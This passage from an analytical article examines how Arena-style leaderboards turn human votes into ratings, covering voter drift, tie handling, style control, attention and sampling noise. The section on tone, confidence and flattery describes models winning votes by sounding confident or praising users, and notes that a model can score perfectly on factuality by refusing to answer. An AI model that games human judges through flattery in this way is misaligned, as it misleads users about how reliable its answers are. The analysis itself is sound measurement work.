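so that β captures only changes within the same pair. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

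The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes on average, with no trend in 2024 (a 95% interval of about 2 points either way for the whole period). That share was less stable in 2023 and fell by up to 9 points in the early months, though on few votes.

Voters might have become stricter, but their requests, the way companies run the models, or the website could also have changed. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by narrowing the comparison in different ways:

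| Explanation tested | Comparison | Monthly rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Harder requests | Only easy English requests without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Models run differently | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Models run differently | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
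| Changes to the site | Only votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different people voting | Each voter compared with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Different people voting | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise persists in every comparison. It also appears among newcomers, whose first votes were 1.25 points harsher for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, so momentary contrast is not the cause. Gradually rising expectations of language models in general fit these results better.

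The evidence is weakest on what people asked, because the public log contains no text. A "voter" is also a network address, which several people may share. Someone who learns what language models can do may ask harder questions in ways that seven labels don't capture, and comparing that person with their own past doesn't rule this out. The rise is about a quarter smaller on easy English requests, so harder questions could explain part of it but are unlikely to explain most of it. The votes also can't show whether people now demand more or have become better at noticing flaws.

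Whatever its causes, the drift is largely common to all models. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 drew more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. After Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month. A set of unchanged models can therefore be used to track how voters' standards change over time.

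Without such a yardstick, the overall share of "both are bad" votes is misleading. By August 2024, a typical model on Arena had an expected score of 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet the share was 20.6%, compared with 19.4% at the start. Anyone who read it as a failure rate would conclude that language models had made no progress in 15 months.

### How undecided votes shrink a rating gap

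Chen and colleagues write that relative verdicts drive Arena's rankings and that these held steady in 2024. That is right for the order of the models. But with half wins, "both are bad" votes also affect the gaps. The table uses the formula for s to show the lead of a model that takes 66.7% of decisive votes, and of one that takes 83.9%, as A does with the ideal judge:

| Undecided votes | Lead at 66.7% of decisive votes | Lead at 83.9% of decisive votes |
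|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 121 | 287 |
| 25%, as half wins | 89 | 195 |
| 35%, as half wins | 77 | 164 |
| 45%, as half wins | 65 | 136 |
| 94.1%, as half wins | 7 | 14 |

An increase in undecided votes from 35% to 45% shrinks the first lead from 77 points to 65, even though neither model has changed and voters who pick a winner prefer the stronger model as often as before. At the pace of 2024, this increase would take about five months. The gaps across the leaderboard as a whole need not shrink in the same way, because new and better models keep the overall share of "both are bad" votes roughly level. The problem arises when someone compares the same two models' lead at two dates, or an older pair's lead with a newer pair's.

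The undecided share can also fall because Arena changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions with one model into comparisons between two, and since May 12 these votes have counted towards the ratings. Arena discards sessions where the user skips the vote, so all the votes it keeps are decisive. If these votes make up a fifth of the votes on a pair, and 35% of the rest are undecided, the pair's undecided share is 28%, and a lead of 77 points becomes 85. Arena corrects these votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier conversation, but neither correction makes up for the missing ties.

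A reader who knows the undecided share for a pair can undo the half-win rule, at least approximately. First convert the published gap into a score s, then use

d = 1/2 + (s − 1/2) / (1 − u)

A published lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64.0%. If 35% of votes are undecided, the higher-rated model wins 71.5% of the decisive ones, equivalent to a lead of 160 points. Treating 64.0% as its share of decisive votes would therefore understate how often voters prefer that model when they pick a winner.

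The share of undecided votes should come from the pair being compared, because related models tie more often than others. At the 43% typical of two sizes from one generation, counting undecided votes as half wins would reduce Llama 3 70B's 105-point lead over Llama 3 8B to 59 points. At the 35% typical of unrelated models, the same decisive votes would give a 67-point lead. Counting half wins therefore hides part of the extra decisiveness between related models that Bakshi and colleagues measured. Their multipliers fall under this rule to 1.19 for versions of one model, 1.10 for sizes and 1.06 for models from one laboratory.

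## Removing the effect of length and formatting

Some decisive votes go to the longer or better formatted answer rather than the more correct one. Style control is meant to remove this effect by including terms for length and formatting when the ratings are fitted, so that models get no credit for either.

### Style as an added term

Suppose each model has a quality q, which for the ideal judge is its task-success log-odds, and a style appeal t, which is what its usual length and layout are worth to voters. Then

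log-odds(A beats B) = (qA − qB) + (tA − tB)

The style term is added to the quality term and doesn't depend on it. It has the same size in logits whether the two models are equally good or far apart. For A at 99% and B at 95%, the quality gap is 1.65 logits, and the rating gap depends on whose style voters prefer:

| Style advantage | Log-odds that A wins | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | A leads by 287 points |
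| A, by 0.5 logits | 2.15 | A leads by 374 |
| B, by 0.5 logits | 1.15 | A leads by 200 |
| B, by 2 logits | −0.35 | B leads by 61 |

If two models have equally appealing styles, style doesn't change the gap between their ratings. Otherwise, it can widen, shrink or reverse the gap.

A style advantage of two logits is far larger than the usual estimates for length or formatting. But voters may respond to only a fraction of a real difference in quality (the attention multiplier), and this multiplier doesn't reduce the style term. If the votes reflect only 29 of A's 287 points, a style advantage of a quarter of a logit, or 43 points, puts B 15 points ahead even though it fails five times as often as A.

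The votes themselves give no warning of this. The terms can be regrouped as (qA + tA) − (qB + tB), which is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model where each strength is q + t. Around any loop of models the strengths cancel, whatever they consist of. A leaderboard that ranked models purely by the appeal of their layout would pass the loop test perfectly, and head-to-head votes would agree with its ratings. (Similarity of style can break the product rule, by making votes more decisive, but that is a separate effect.)

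### How a joint fit separates style from strength

Style control works only because a model's answers vary. Suppose A and B meet in 2,000 decisive votes, and A's answer is usually the longer one, always by the same proportion:

| Longer answer | Votes | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 1,800 | 60% |
| B's | 200 | 48% |

A wins 58.8% overall, which is a lead of 62 points. The log-odds in the first row equal A's strength advantage plus the effect of length, or 0.41. In the second row, they equal the advantage minus the effect, or −0.08. Solving the two equations gives an advantage of 0.16 logits and a length effect of 0.24. The adjusted lead is 28 points, and length accounts for the rest.

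If A's answers had always been longer by that amount, the second row would be empty, and the votes in the first row could not separate the effect of A's strength from the effect of length. Even with 200 votes in the second row, the adjusted lead has a margin of error of 25 points, compared with 15 for the unadjusted lead. Arena estimates the length effect much more precisely by pooling votes across all its models, but to do so it must assume that length has the same effect for every pair of models.

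LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) set out the procedure that Arena adopted:

1. For each answer, count the tokens (words or pieces of words) and three kinds of Markdown formatting: headers, bold passages and list items.
2. For each of these four features, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum, (fA − fB)/(fA + fB). An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores 0.02, while 40 against 20 scores 0.33, although both differ by 20 tokens.
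3. Rescale each feature by its standard deviation across all votes, so that the coefficients are comparable. Call the results z1 to z4.
4. Fit the strengths and the four style coefficients together, with log-odds(A beats B) = sA − sB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4.
5. Rank the models by their strengths s, leaving out the style terms.

AlpacaEval, the automatic leaderboard that compares every model with one baseline, has a length-controlled version based on the same kind of regression. It estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Its length term is tanh(d/σ), where d is the difference in tokens and σ is the standard deviation of d. A 20-token difference therefore counts the same between answers of 520 and 500 tokens as between answers of 40 and 20, and the term levels off when differences are very large. In the results of Xu, Ruis and colleagues,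 the adjustment brought AlpacaEval's ranking much closer to Arena's, presumably because AlpacaEval's judge favored length more than Arena's voters did.

### Arena's ratings with and without the adjustment

In August 2024, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore gained about a quarter of a logit, or 43 rating points. The three formatting features added only 3 to 5 points each.

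The analysis began with the question of why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from a tie for sixth to eleventh, and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

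LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the formatting effects second-order, but adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to fourteenth place, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, so in a fit with only the formatting terms, their coefficients include part of the effect of length. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when length is left out, so a fit with all four terms is more trustworthy than a fit with any one of them.

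The adjusted ranking was optional at first but, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has been the default view since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. On August 26, 2025, it changed the search leaderboard's default to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. For ordinary chat, LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

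Since the default changed, a published 100-point lead implies a 64% share of the votes only if the two models' answers do not differ in style. If the higher-rated model's answers are typically one standard deviation shorter, its lead in actual votes is 43 points smaller, by the 2024 coefficient, and its expected share is 58%. Someone who wants to predict votes should use the unadjusted ratings. The correction for undecided votes also needs the unadjusted gap, because it starts from the score a model actually received.

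### The same adjustment on other votes

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. People then compared these assistants with one another and with Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant made from that base model. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Style control reduced Instruct's lead over the best of the ten from 21 points to 1.

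They fitted their own coefficients in two rounds of voting:

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With so few votes, the margins of error are around ±0.2, which means much of the change between rounds may be noise. Both estimates are still clearly above Arena's figure, so lists seem to have mattered more to these voters than to Arena's.

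SEAL Showdown, the leaderboard whose voters use a chat application from Scale AI, adjusts for the difference in tokens, the difference in the number of Markdown elements, and the difference in loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of that difference must come from better models writing more, because these are raw win rates. The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of five models:

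| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models write the longest answers and lose the most from the length adjustment. OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text, so adjusting for Markdown raised it by four places, but the other two adjustments cancelled the gain.

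A larger French dataset shows less clearly which features matter. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Fitted alone, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% with the other formatting features in the fit, and to 11% with length and language features as well. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48. Yet adding the length and language features to the formatting features raised the share of votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Small changes in the statistical model can evidently produce large changes in rank, at least where many language models have similar scores.

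### When length is part of the answer

The main objection to style control is that a long answer may be better because it contains more. LMSYS raises this objection itself, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right.

Suppose A gets its extra tasks right in this way, and the judge looks only at correctness. Answers with full working win more often, so the fit gives length a positive coefficient even though the judge ignores it. Adjusting for length then removes part of A's real lead. Scale AI's loading-time term carries the same risk. Its voters favored slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of thoroughness. But models that think for longer are slower, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on hard requests. An adjustment for loading time doesn't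 separate the effect of a better answer from the effect of a longer wait.

One of the assistants in the experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how hard the two are to separate. The agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first trained an assistant whose median answer was 61 tokens long, perhaps three sentences. After receiving the votes, it trained a second version with a median of 508 tokens. The style-adjusted gap between its assistant and NVIDIA's shrank from 207 points to 35. Perhaps the short answers had left out what people needed, in which case the adjustment was right to preserve the gain. Or a single coefficient for length may be too crude to correct for such a large difference in length.

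Defenders of style control can argue that it only estimates how people would vote between answers of equal length and layout, and that the unadjusted ratings remain available. This is a fair reason to publish both ratings, but a weaker reason to treat the adjusted one as the truer measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues did not show that their adjusted rankings matched external benchmarks better than the raw ones. They recommend printing the two side by side to test how much a ranking depends on presentation.

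A randomized experiment could improve on both the adjusted and unadjusted leads. If voters saw the same content at randomly assigned lengths, the difference in votes would measure the effect of length alone. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. Until there are results from one, the two leads are best read as estimates under different assumptions. The actual gap in task success may lie outside the range between them, because unmeasured style and errors that voters miss affect both.

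### Tone, confidence and flattery

Style control adjusts only for measured features, such as the number of headers and list items. It misses the appeal of a model that sounds confident or praises users' questions. In the formula for log-odds, that appeal stays in t and is estimated as part of the model's strength. A high rating could therefore mean that a model is more persuasive rather than more often right.

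The French votes show that features outside Arena's four can matter. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how varied an answer's vocabulary is within a moving window of 50 tokens. A one-standard-deviation lead in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to 27 rating points, while the same lead in length corresponded to 14 points in the joint fit. Varied wording may reflect better content. Arena has also extended its adjustment to sentiment, and likewise warns that a positive tone and a good answer may go together.

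Adding more features can't completely solve the problem. If a model flatters its users equally in every answer, the effect of the flattery can't be estimated because the flattery doesn't vary, just as in the example where A's answers were always longer. Only a comparison with something other than votes would reveal that effect.

Developers also have a reason to train for such appeal. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, updated its policies, and said it would add the downloadable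 version of Maverick.

The customized model's rating was no evidence about the downloadable model, which had a similar name, but the episode doesn't show that the customized model was worse at tasks. On SEAL Showdown that September, a standard version of Maverick had the second-lowest score of 13 models, though it was competing against newer ones.

### Votes compared with checked facts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

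The largest comparison comes from Arena itself, which sells evaluations to AI developers. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced an optional ranking on July 14, 2026, that combines votes with factual accuracy. The software breaks each answer into single claims, keeps those that a web search could verify, and uses search agents to estimate the probability that each is true. Arena checked over 2 million claims this way, from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. In text answers, 87% of the claims were true.

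Across models, preference and factuality had a weak positive correlation, and Arena describes the two as largely independent. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a model's claims are true. Most of the models that voters liked best lose points as the weight on factuality rises. OpenAI and Grok models gain or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady.

This doesn't mean the voters were fooled. Arena points out that a model can score perfectly on factuality by refusing to provide information, and voters are right to dislike that. Claims also vary less in quality than whole answers do, and the search agents make mistakes, both of which would weaken the correlation.

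Huang and colleagues found closer agreement when they compared votes with benchmarks. Across their ten assistants, people's ratings correlated with progress on tests of ability (0.73). These assistants covered a wide range of quality, which makes agreement more likely. Even so, the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth with voters. When the agents retrained their assistants using the votes, eight of the ten improved their adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant. However, the changes in rating were unrelated to the changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19).

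Factual accuracy isn't task success either. A text answer on Arena contains five checkable claims on average. If each claim were independently 87% likely to be true, only about half of five-claim answers would be free of false claims. The real share should be higher because errors probably cluster in the same answers, but the 87% alone isn't enough to calculate it.

Arena also compares answers by the average probability that their claims are true, not by the number of errors. An answer with ten claims, 90% of them true, contains one false claim on average, while an answer with five claims, 88% of them true, contains 0.6. The longer answer wins the factuality comparison, although a reader who needs every claim to be right would do better with the shorter one. Arena then scales these results to vary as much as the votes do and gives them a default weight of 25%. The combined rating penalizes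 confident errors that style control would miss, but a 100-point gap in it doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in votes, true claims or completed tasks.

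## Testing whether the judges can see the difference

When the votes between two models split evenly, their answers may be equally good, or one model may be better in a way that voters rarely notice. For example, voters may split evenly on two birthday poems because the poems are equally good. They will also split evenly on two tax calculations if nobody notices that one uses last year's rates. In Xing's terms, the poems are "hard because close" and the calculations "hard because hidden", but a leaderboard shows the same small rating gap for both.

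### Attention as a multiplier

Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

log-odds(voter chooses A) = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in quality, which a voter would see after checking everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is the share of that difference that affects the vote. The default η is a bias towards one answer for reasons unrelated to quality, such as its position on the screen.

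The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more. β is 1 divided by the effort of getting information, so it depends on the comparison as well as the voter. For example, checking a citation takes more work than spotting gibberish. Xing derives the formula exactly only under narrow conditions and otherwise uses it as a simplification.

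The table shows what happens for the running pair as attention falls, assuming no default and a Δ of 1.65 logits, the difference between 99% and 95%. The last column uses a rule from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) that a test needs about 2.63/δ² decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a lead, where δ is the distance of the vote share from one half.

| Attention multiplier | A's share of decisive votes | Rating gap | Votes needed to detect the lead |
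|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 287 points | 23 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 143 points | 69 |
| 0.25 | 60.2% | 72 points | 254 |
| 0.1 | 54.1% | 29 points | 1,550 |

Once the multiplier β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Xing proves that, in general, the information one vote carries about Δ is β² × q(1 − q), where q is the chance of choosing A. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative about the gap when q is near one half. But if β is zero and there is no default, q is also one half, and the vote contains no information about quality.

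### What the votes can't separate

Voters with a multiplier of 0.25 give A a 60.2% share. Fully attentive voters would give the same share to a model only 0.41 logits better than B. The votes determine only the product β × Δ, which is 0.41 in both cases, and more votes would only make the estimate of that product more precise.

If voters have a default, even the direction of the quality difference is uncertain. B could be better by one logit, but if voters respond to only a quarter of that difference and their default favours A by 0.66 logits, the votes again favour A by 0.41 logits. Xing proves that for any assumed qualities and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. A more complex statistical model can't resolve this without outside information.

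If every pair of models has the same multiplier and there are no defaults, the damage is limited. Each rating is then the true quality times β, so the order is right and the loop test passes, but every gap is too small by the same factor. The order can go wrong when attention differs between pairs. The three models in the earlier loop example could have these true differences:

| Pair | True difference, in logits | Attention multiplier | Log-odds of the vote | Share for the better model |
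|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit still rates B about 19 points above A because judges can easily see B's advantage over C but not A's larger one. More votes would not correct the order, since the shares in the table are already exact.

### A ceiling on rating gaps

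An attention multiplier shrinks every rating gap in proportion, so a large enough difference in quality still produces a large gap. But if a judge sometimes mistakes the wrong answer for the right one, the rating gap can't exceed a fixed limit, however large the difference in quality.

Start with the ideal judge, who looks only at correctness, and change one thing. When exactly one answer is right, the judge votes for it with probability a and for the wrong one with probability 1 − a. Let d be A's share of decisive votes under a perfect judge, which is 83.9% for the running pair. A's share is now

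s = a × d + (1 − a)(1 − d) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(d − 1/2)

If a is above one half, this is largest when d = 1, meaning that B is never right when A is wrong. Then s = a, and so

rating gap ≤ logit(a) = 173.7 × ln(a/(1 − a)) points

| Chance of recognizing the right answer | Highest possible gap | A (99%) over B (95%) | A model at 99.9% over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 287 | 688 |
| 90% | 382 | 211 | 355 |
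| 80% | 241 | 150 | 229 |
| 70% | 147 | 97 | 141 |
| 60% | 70 | 47 | 68 |

When judges are right 70% of the time, a model can become much more reliable and gain little on a leaderboard. Cutting A's failures from 10 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000 adds 44 points to its lead over B, instead of the about 400 it would add if the judges were always right.

A's measured lead depends on what judges do when they can't tell which answer is right. Suppose 40% of voters can tell and 60% can't. If the 60% guess, half of them guess correctly, so a is 0.7 and A leads by 97 points. If they vote "tie" and the fit drops ties, only the informed votes remain and A leads by the full 287 points. If the fit instead counts a tie as half a win for each model, as Arena almost certainly does, a tie has the same average effect as a guess. A then leads by 97 points again, before any dilution from tasks that both models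 get right or both get wrong.

Many voters seem to pick a winner even when neither answer is much better. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found over 1,000 requests that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner on 79% of them, compared with 72.5% of all requests. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary, although some people may prefer a warmer or shorter hello.

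The ceiling applies only to the part of a rating gap that comes from correctness. If voters also like the better model's style, the gap can exceed it. Actual gaps are often large. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that the stronger model typically won 82% of those votes, a lead of about 265 points. Those pairs probably overrepresent clear differences, but a 70% recognition rate alone can't explain leads that large. Voters evidently notice some difference between a good model and a poor one. A low ceiling is more plausible between two strong models, whose remaining errors are harder to find.

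A ceiling also breaks the product rule, but only slightly. At a = 0.7, the model at 99.9% leads A by 118 points and A leads B by 97. These add up to 215, but the model leads B by only 141 when the two are compared directly. Fitting ratings to all three pairs spreads the discrepancy among them, so each predicted share is off by about 3 percentage points. Xing found an average misfit of about 2 percentage points on Arena, which is close to that, so the loop test is a poor way to detect a ceiling.

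### Sampling noise is a different problem

Too few votes can also hide a difference. It takes about 4,600 decisive votes between two closely matched models to reduce the 95% margin of error on their rating gap to 10 points. If judges recognize the right answer 70% of the time, A's estimated lead over B after that many votes would be 97 points, give or take 10. A hundred times as many votes would reduce the margin to 1 point but leave the estimate at 97, even though the true gap in task-success log-odds is equivalent to 287 points.

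Lee shows that noise is often the problem. If a model wins 56% of a small pilot, a reliable verdict requires about 731 decisive votes, but Lee puts a typical Arena budget at 500 or fewer per pair. Finding no clear winner with that budget isn't evidence that the models are equal. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the models' code, 41% of comparisons had a winning share between 50% and 60%. Running the code should make judging easier, but those figures alone can't show whether the models were close or the voters missed the bugs.

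Very few votes can decide the order at the top of a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

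Both votes were losses by the second-placed version to far weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote affects a rating in proportion to how unexpected the result is. A loss to a near-equal has about half the effect of a loss to a model that should almost never win. When the leaders are nearly level, two such upsets can decide which one ranks first.

| Votes | Judge | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
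|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People, mostly experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the ranking from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, is more robust because experts judged the answers and the questions were written to reveal differences between models. The experts can't be the main reason, since the ranking is almost as robust when a language model judges the answers. MT-Bench also ranks only six models, so its top two are less likely to be nearly tied.

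The Arena result shows that the first two models were almost tied, which a reader could also learn from their margins of error. It doesn't show whether they were almost equally capable, and compression makes such near-ties more common. The search picked the most damaging votes out of tens of thousands, so the result doesn't mean that two random votes could have changed the leader.

### Do voters notice mistakes?

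Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, which is evidence that voters weren't getting worse at telling answers apart. But this doesn't show that voters were good at it, because the share would also stay flat if they consistently recognized the better answer only 70% of the time. The votes were also on unchanged models, so the finding can't rule out that newer models make subtler mistakes.

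The one-sided votes between versions of the same model are better evidence that voters can see fine differences, but we can't tell from the votes whether the difference was a corrected error or a nicer opening sentence.

In the experiment where AI agents trained assistants, Huang, Wang and colleagues checked that voters were paying attention by including comparisons with one off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. The researchers also discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. After this and other filters, 1,291 of the first round's 1,685 ordinary votes remained. An off-topic answer is about the easiest flaw to spot, so these pass rates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value of *a*.

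Correctness appears to influence votes on questions with definite answers. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) selected 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Arena and scored the answers on 12 qualities. They trained a program to predict the votes from these scores and measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors.

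Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right, regardless of truth. When three of the researchers scored a sample by hand, plausibility ranked second for the Arena votes and correctness fourth. On MT-Bench, correctness ranked first. Correct answers usually sound right too, so the analysis can't cleanly separate voters who checked the reasoning from voters who liked how it sounded. The results still make it unlikely that votes on mathematics are unrelated to which answer is correct.

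The evidence that voters miss mistakes is mostly anecdotal. Surge AI, which sells data labeling and so benefits from doubts about volunteer voters, gives examples of wrong answers that won on Arena. According to one winning answer, a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which actually has nearly twice the area. Such examples show that voters can be wrong about checkable facts, but not how often, because a critic could find some even if these errors were rare.

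*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 cases from rated conversations. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented books by real authors. But most of the conversations weren't about facts, so a user could reasonably have cared about something other than accuracy.

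*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests why judges may miss differences between answers. Its evaluators often skimmed for familiar names and keywords, had trouble detecting contradictions, and tended to fill in the gaps in fluent answers themselves. Arena gives a simpler reason for adding its factuality ranking. Checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect whether the claims are true.

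The closest evidence for an actual detection rate comes from a different task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

Suppose that voters flag errors in answers at the same rates, and choose the unflagged answer when they flag only one. If they guess in all other cases, they pick the right answer with probability

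a = 1/2 + (0.44 − 0.10)/2 = 0.67

which puts the ceiling at 123 points. It would be 67 points for the smallest errors and 168 for the largest. If voters pressed "tie" instead of guessing and the fit dropped the ties, the ceiling would be about 340 points. Rating a video isn't the same as comparing two answers, so these figures only illustrate what imperfect detection can do. They do suggest that a recognition rate around 70% is not far-fetched, even for experts.

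### Experts compared with the crowd

If ordinary voters miss differences that experts can see, gaps between models should widen when experts vote. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides a test using the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models.

On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because pairs that a group agrees on tend to be easier. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so expert judgment is hardly a fixed standard.

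Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha cautions that this is partly luck, because a shift of the same size would have an 86% chance of changing the order of ten evenly spaced models. The sizes of the shifts are more informative. Moving from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was about 20 points. If the experts' attention multiplier had been double the crowd's, that gap would have nearly doubled, but these shifts can change it by 5 points at most.

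So on these requests, these experts did not reveal large gaps that the crowd had missed, though both groups may have missed the same errors. The result also comes from only six models, so it is weak evidence about comparisons among today's strongest ones.

Arena's own expert ranking, which uses only the hardest requests from expert users, seems to give the opposite result. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking for 139 models on December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points in the general ranking (1460 to 1465) but led by 105 in the expert ranking (1545 to 1440). Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher in the expert ranking than in the general one, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower.

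LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. But greater attention to the same differences can't fully explain why experts put Opus ahead, because it would widen Opus's 5-point general deficit rather than turn it into a lead. Sampling error could hide a small general lead for Opus, but experts would then have to be many times as attentive as everyone else. More likely, they asked for different things or wanted different qualities in an answer. Opus may succeed more often on hard requests, in which case the general ranking could be accurate for ordinary ones.

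The pair is also an extreme example chosen to show a contrast. Both the requests and the voters differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. Having experts and ordinary voters judge the same expert requests would isolate it.

Using language-model judges doesn't reproduce expert judgment either. All three that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

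### Measuring recognition directly

The simplest test uses requests with known answers. Arena's public data already include some, such as the 205 versions that Jung and colleagues found of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Anyone can take the comparisons where only one model answered three and count how often that model won. People who ask that question usually know the answer, so the result would overstate how well voters recognize correct answers in general. A fairer set would also include questions whose answers the voters don't know but a researcher can verify.

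Planted errors allow more control. The tester changes one fact or step in a correct answer and asks people to choose between the original and the altered version. Length and layout stay the same, so style can't decide the vote. The share choosing the original estimates a, provided that people who see no difference have to guess. The errors should resemble the mistakes that strong models make, because detection depends heavily on an error's size. The test also needs many different errors, because hundreds of votes on a single error measure only how noticeable that error is.

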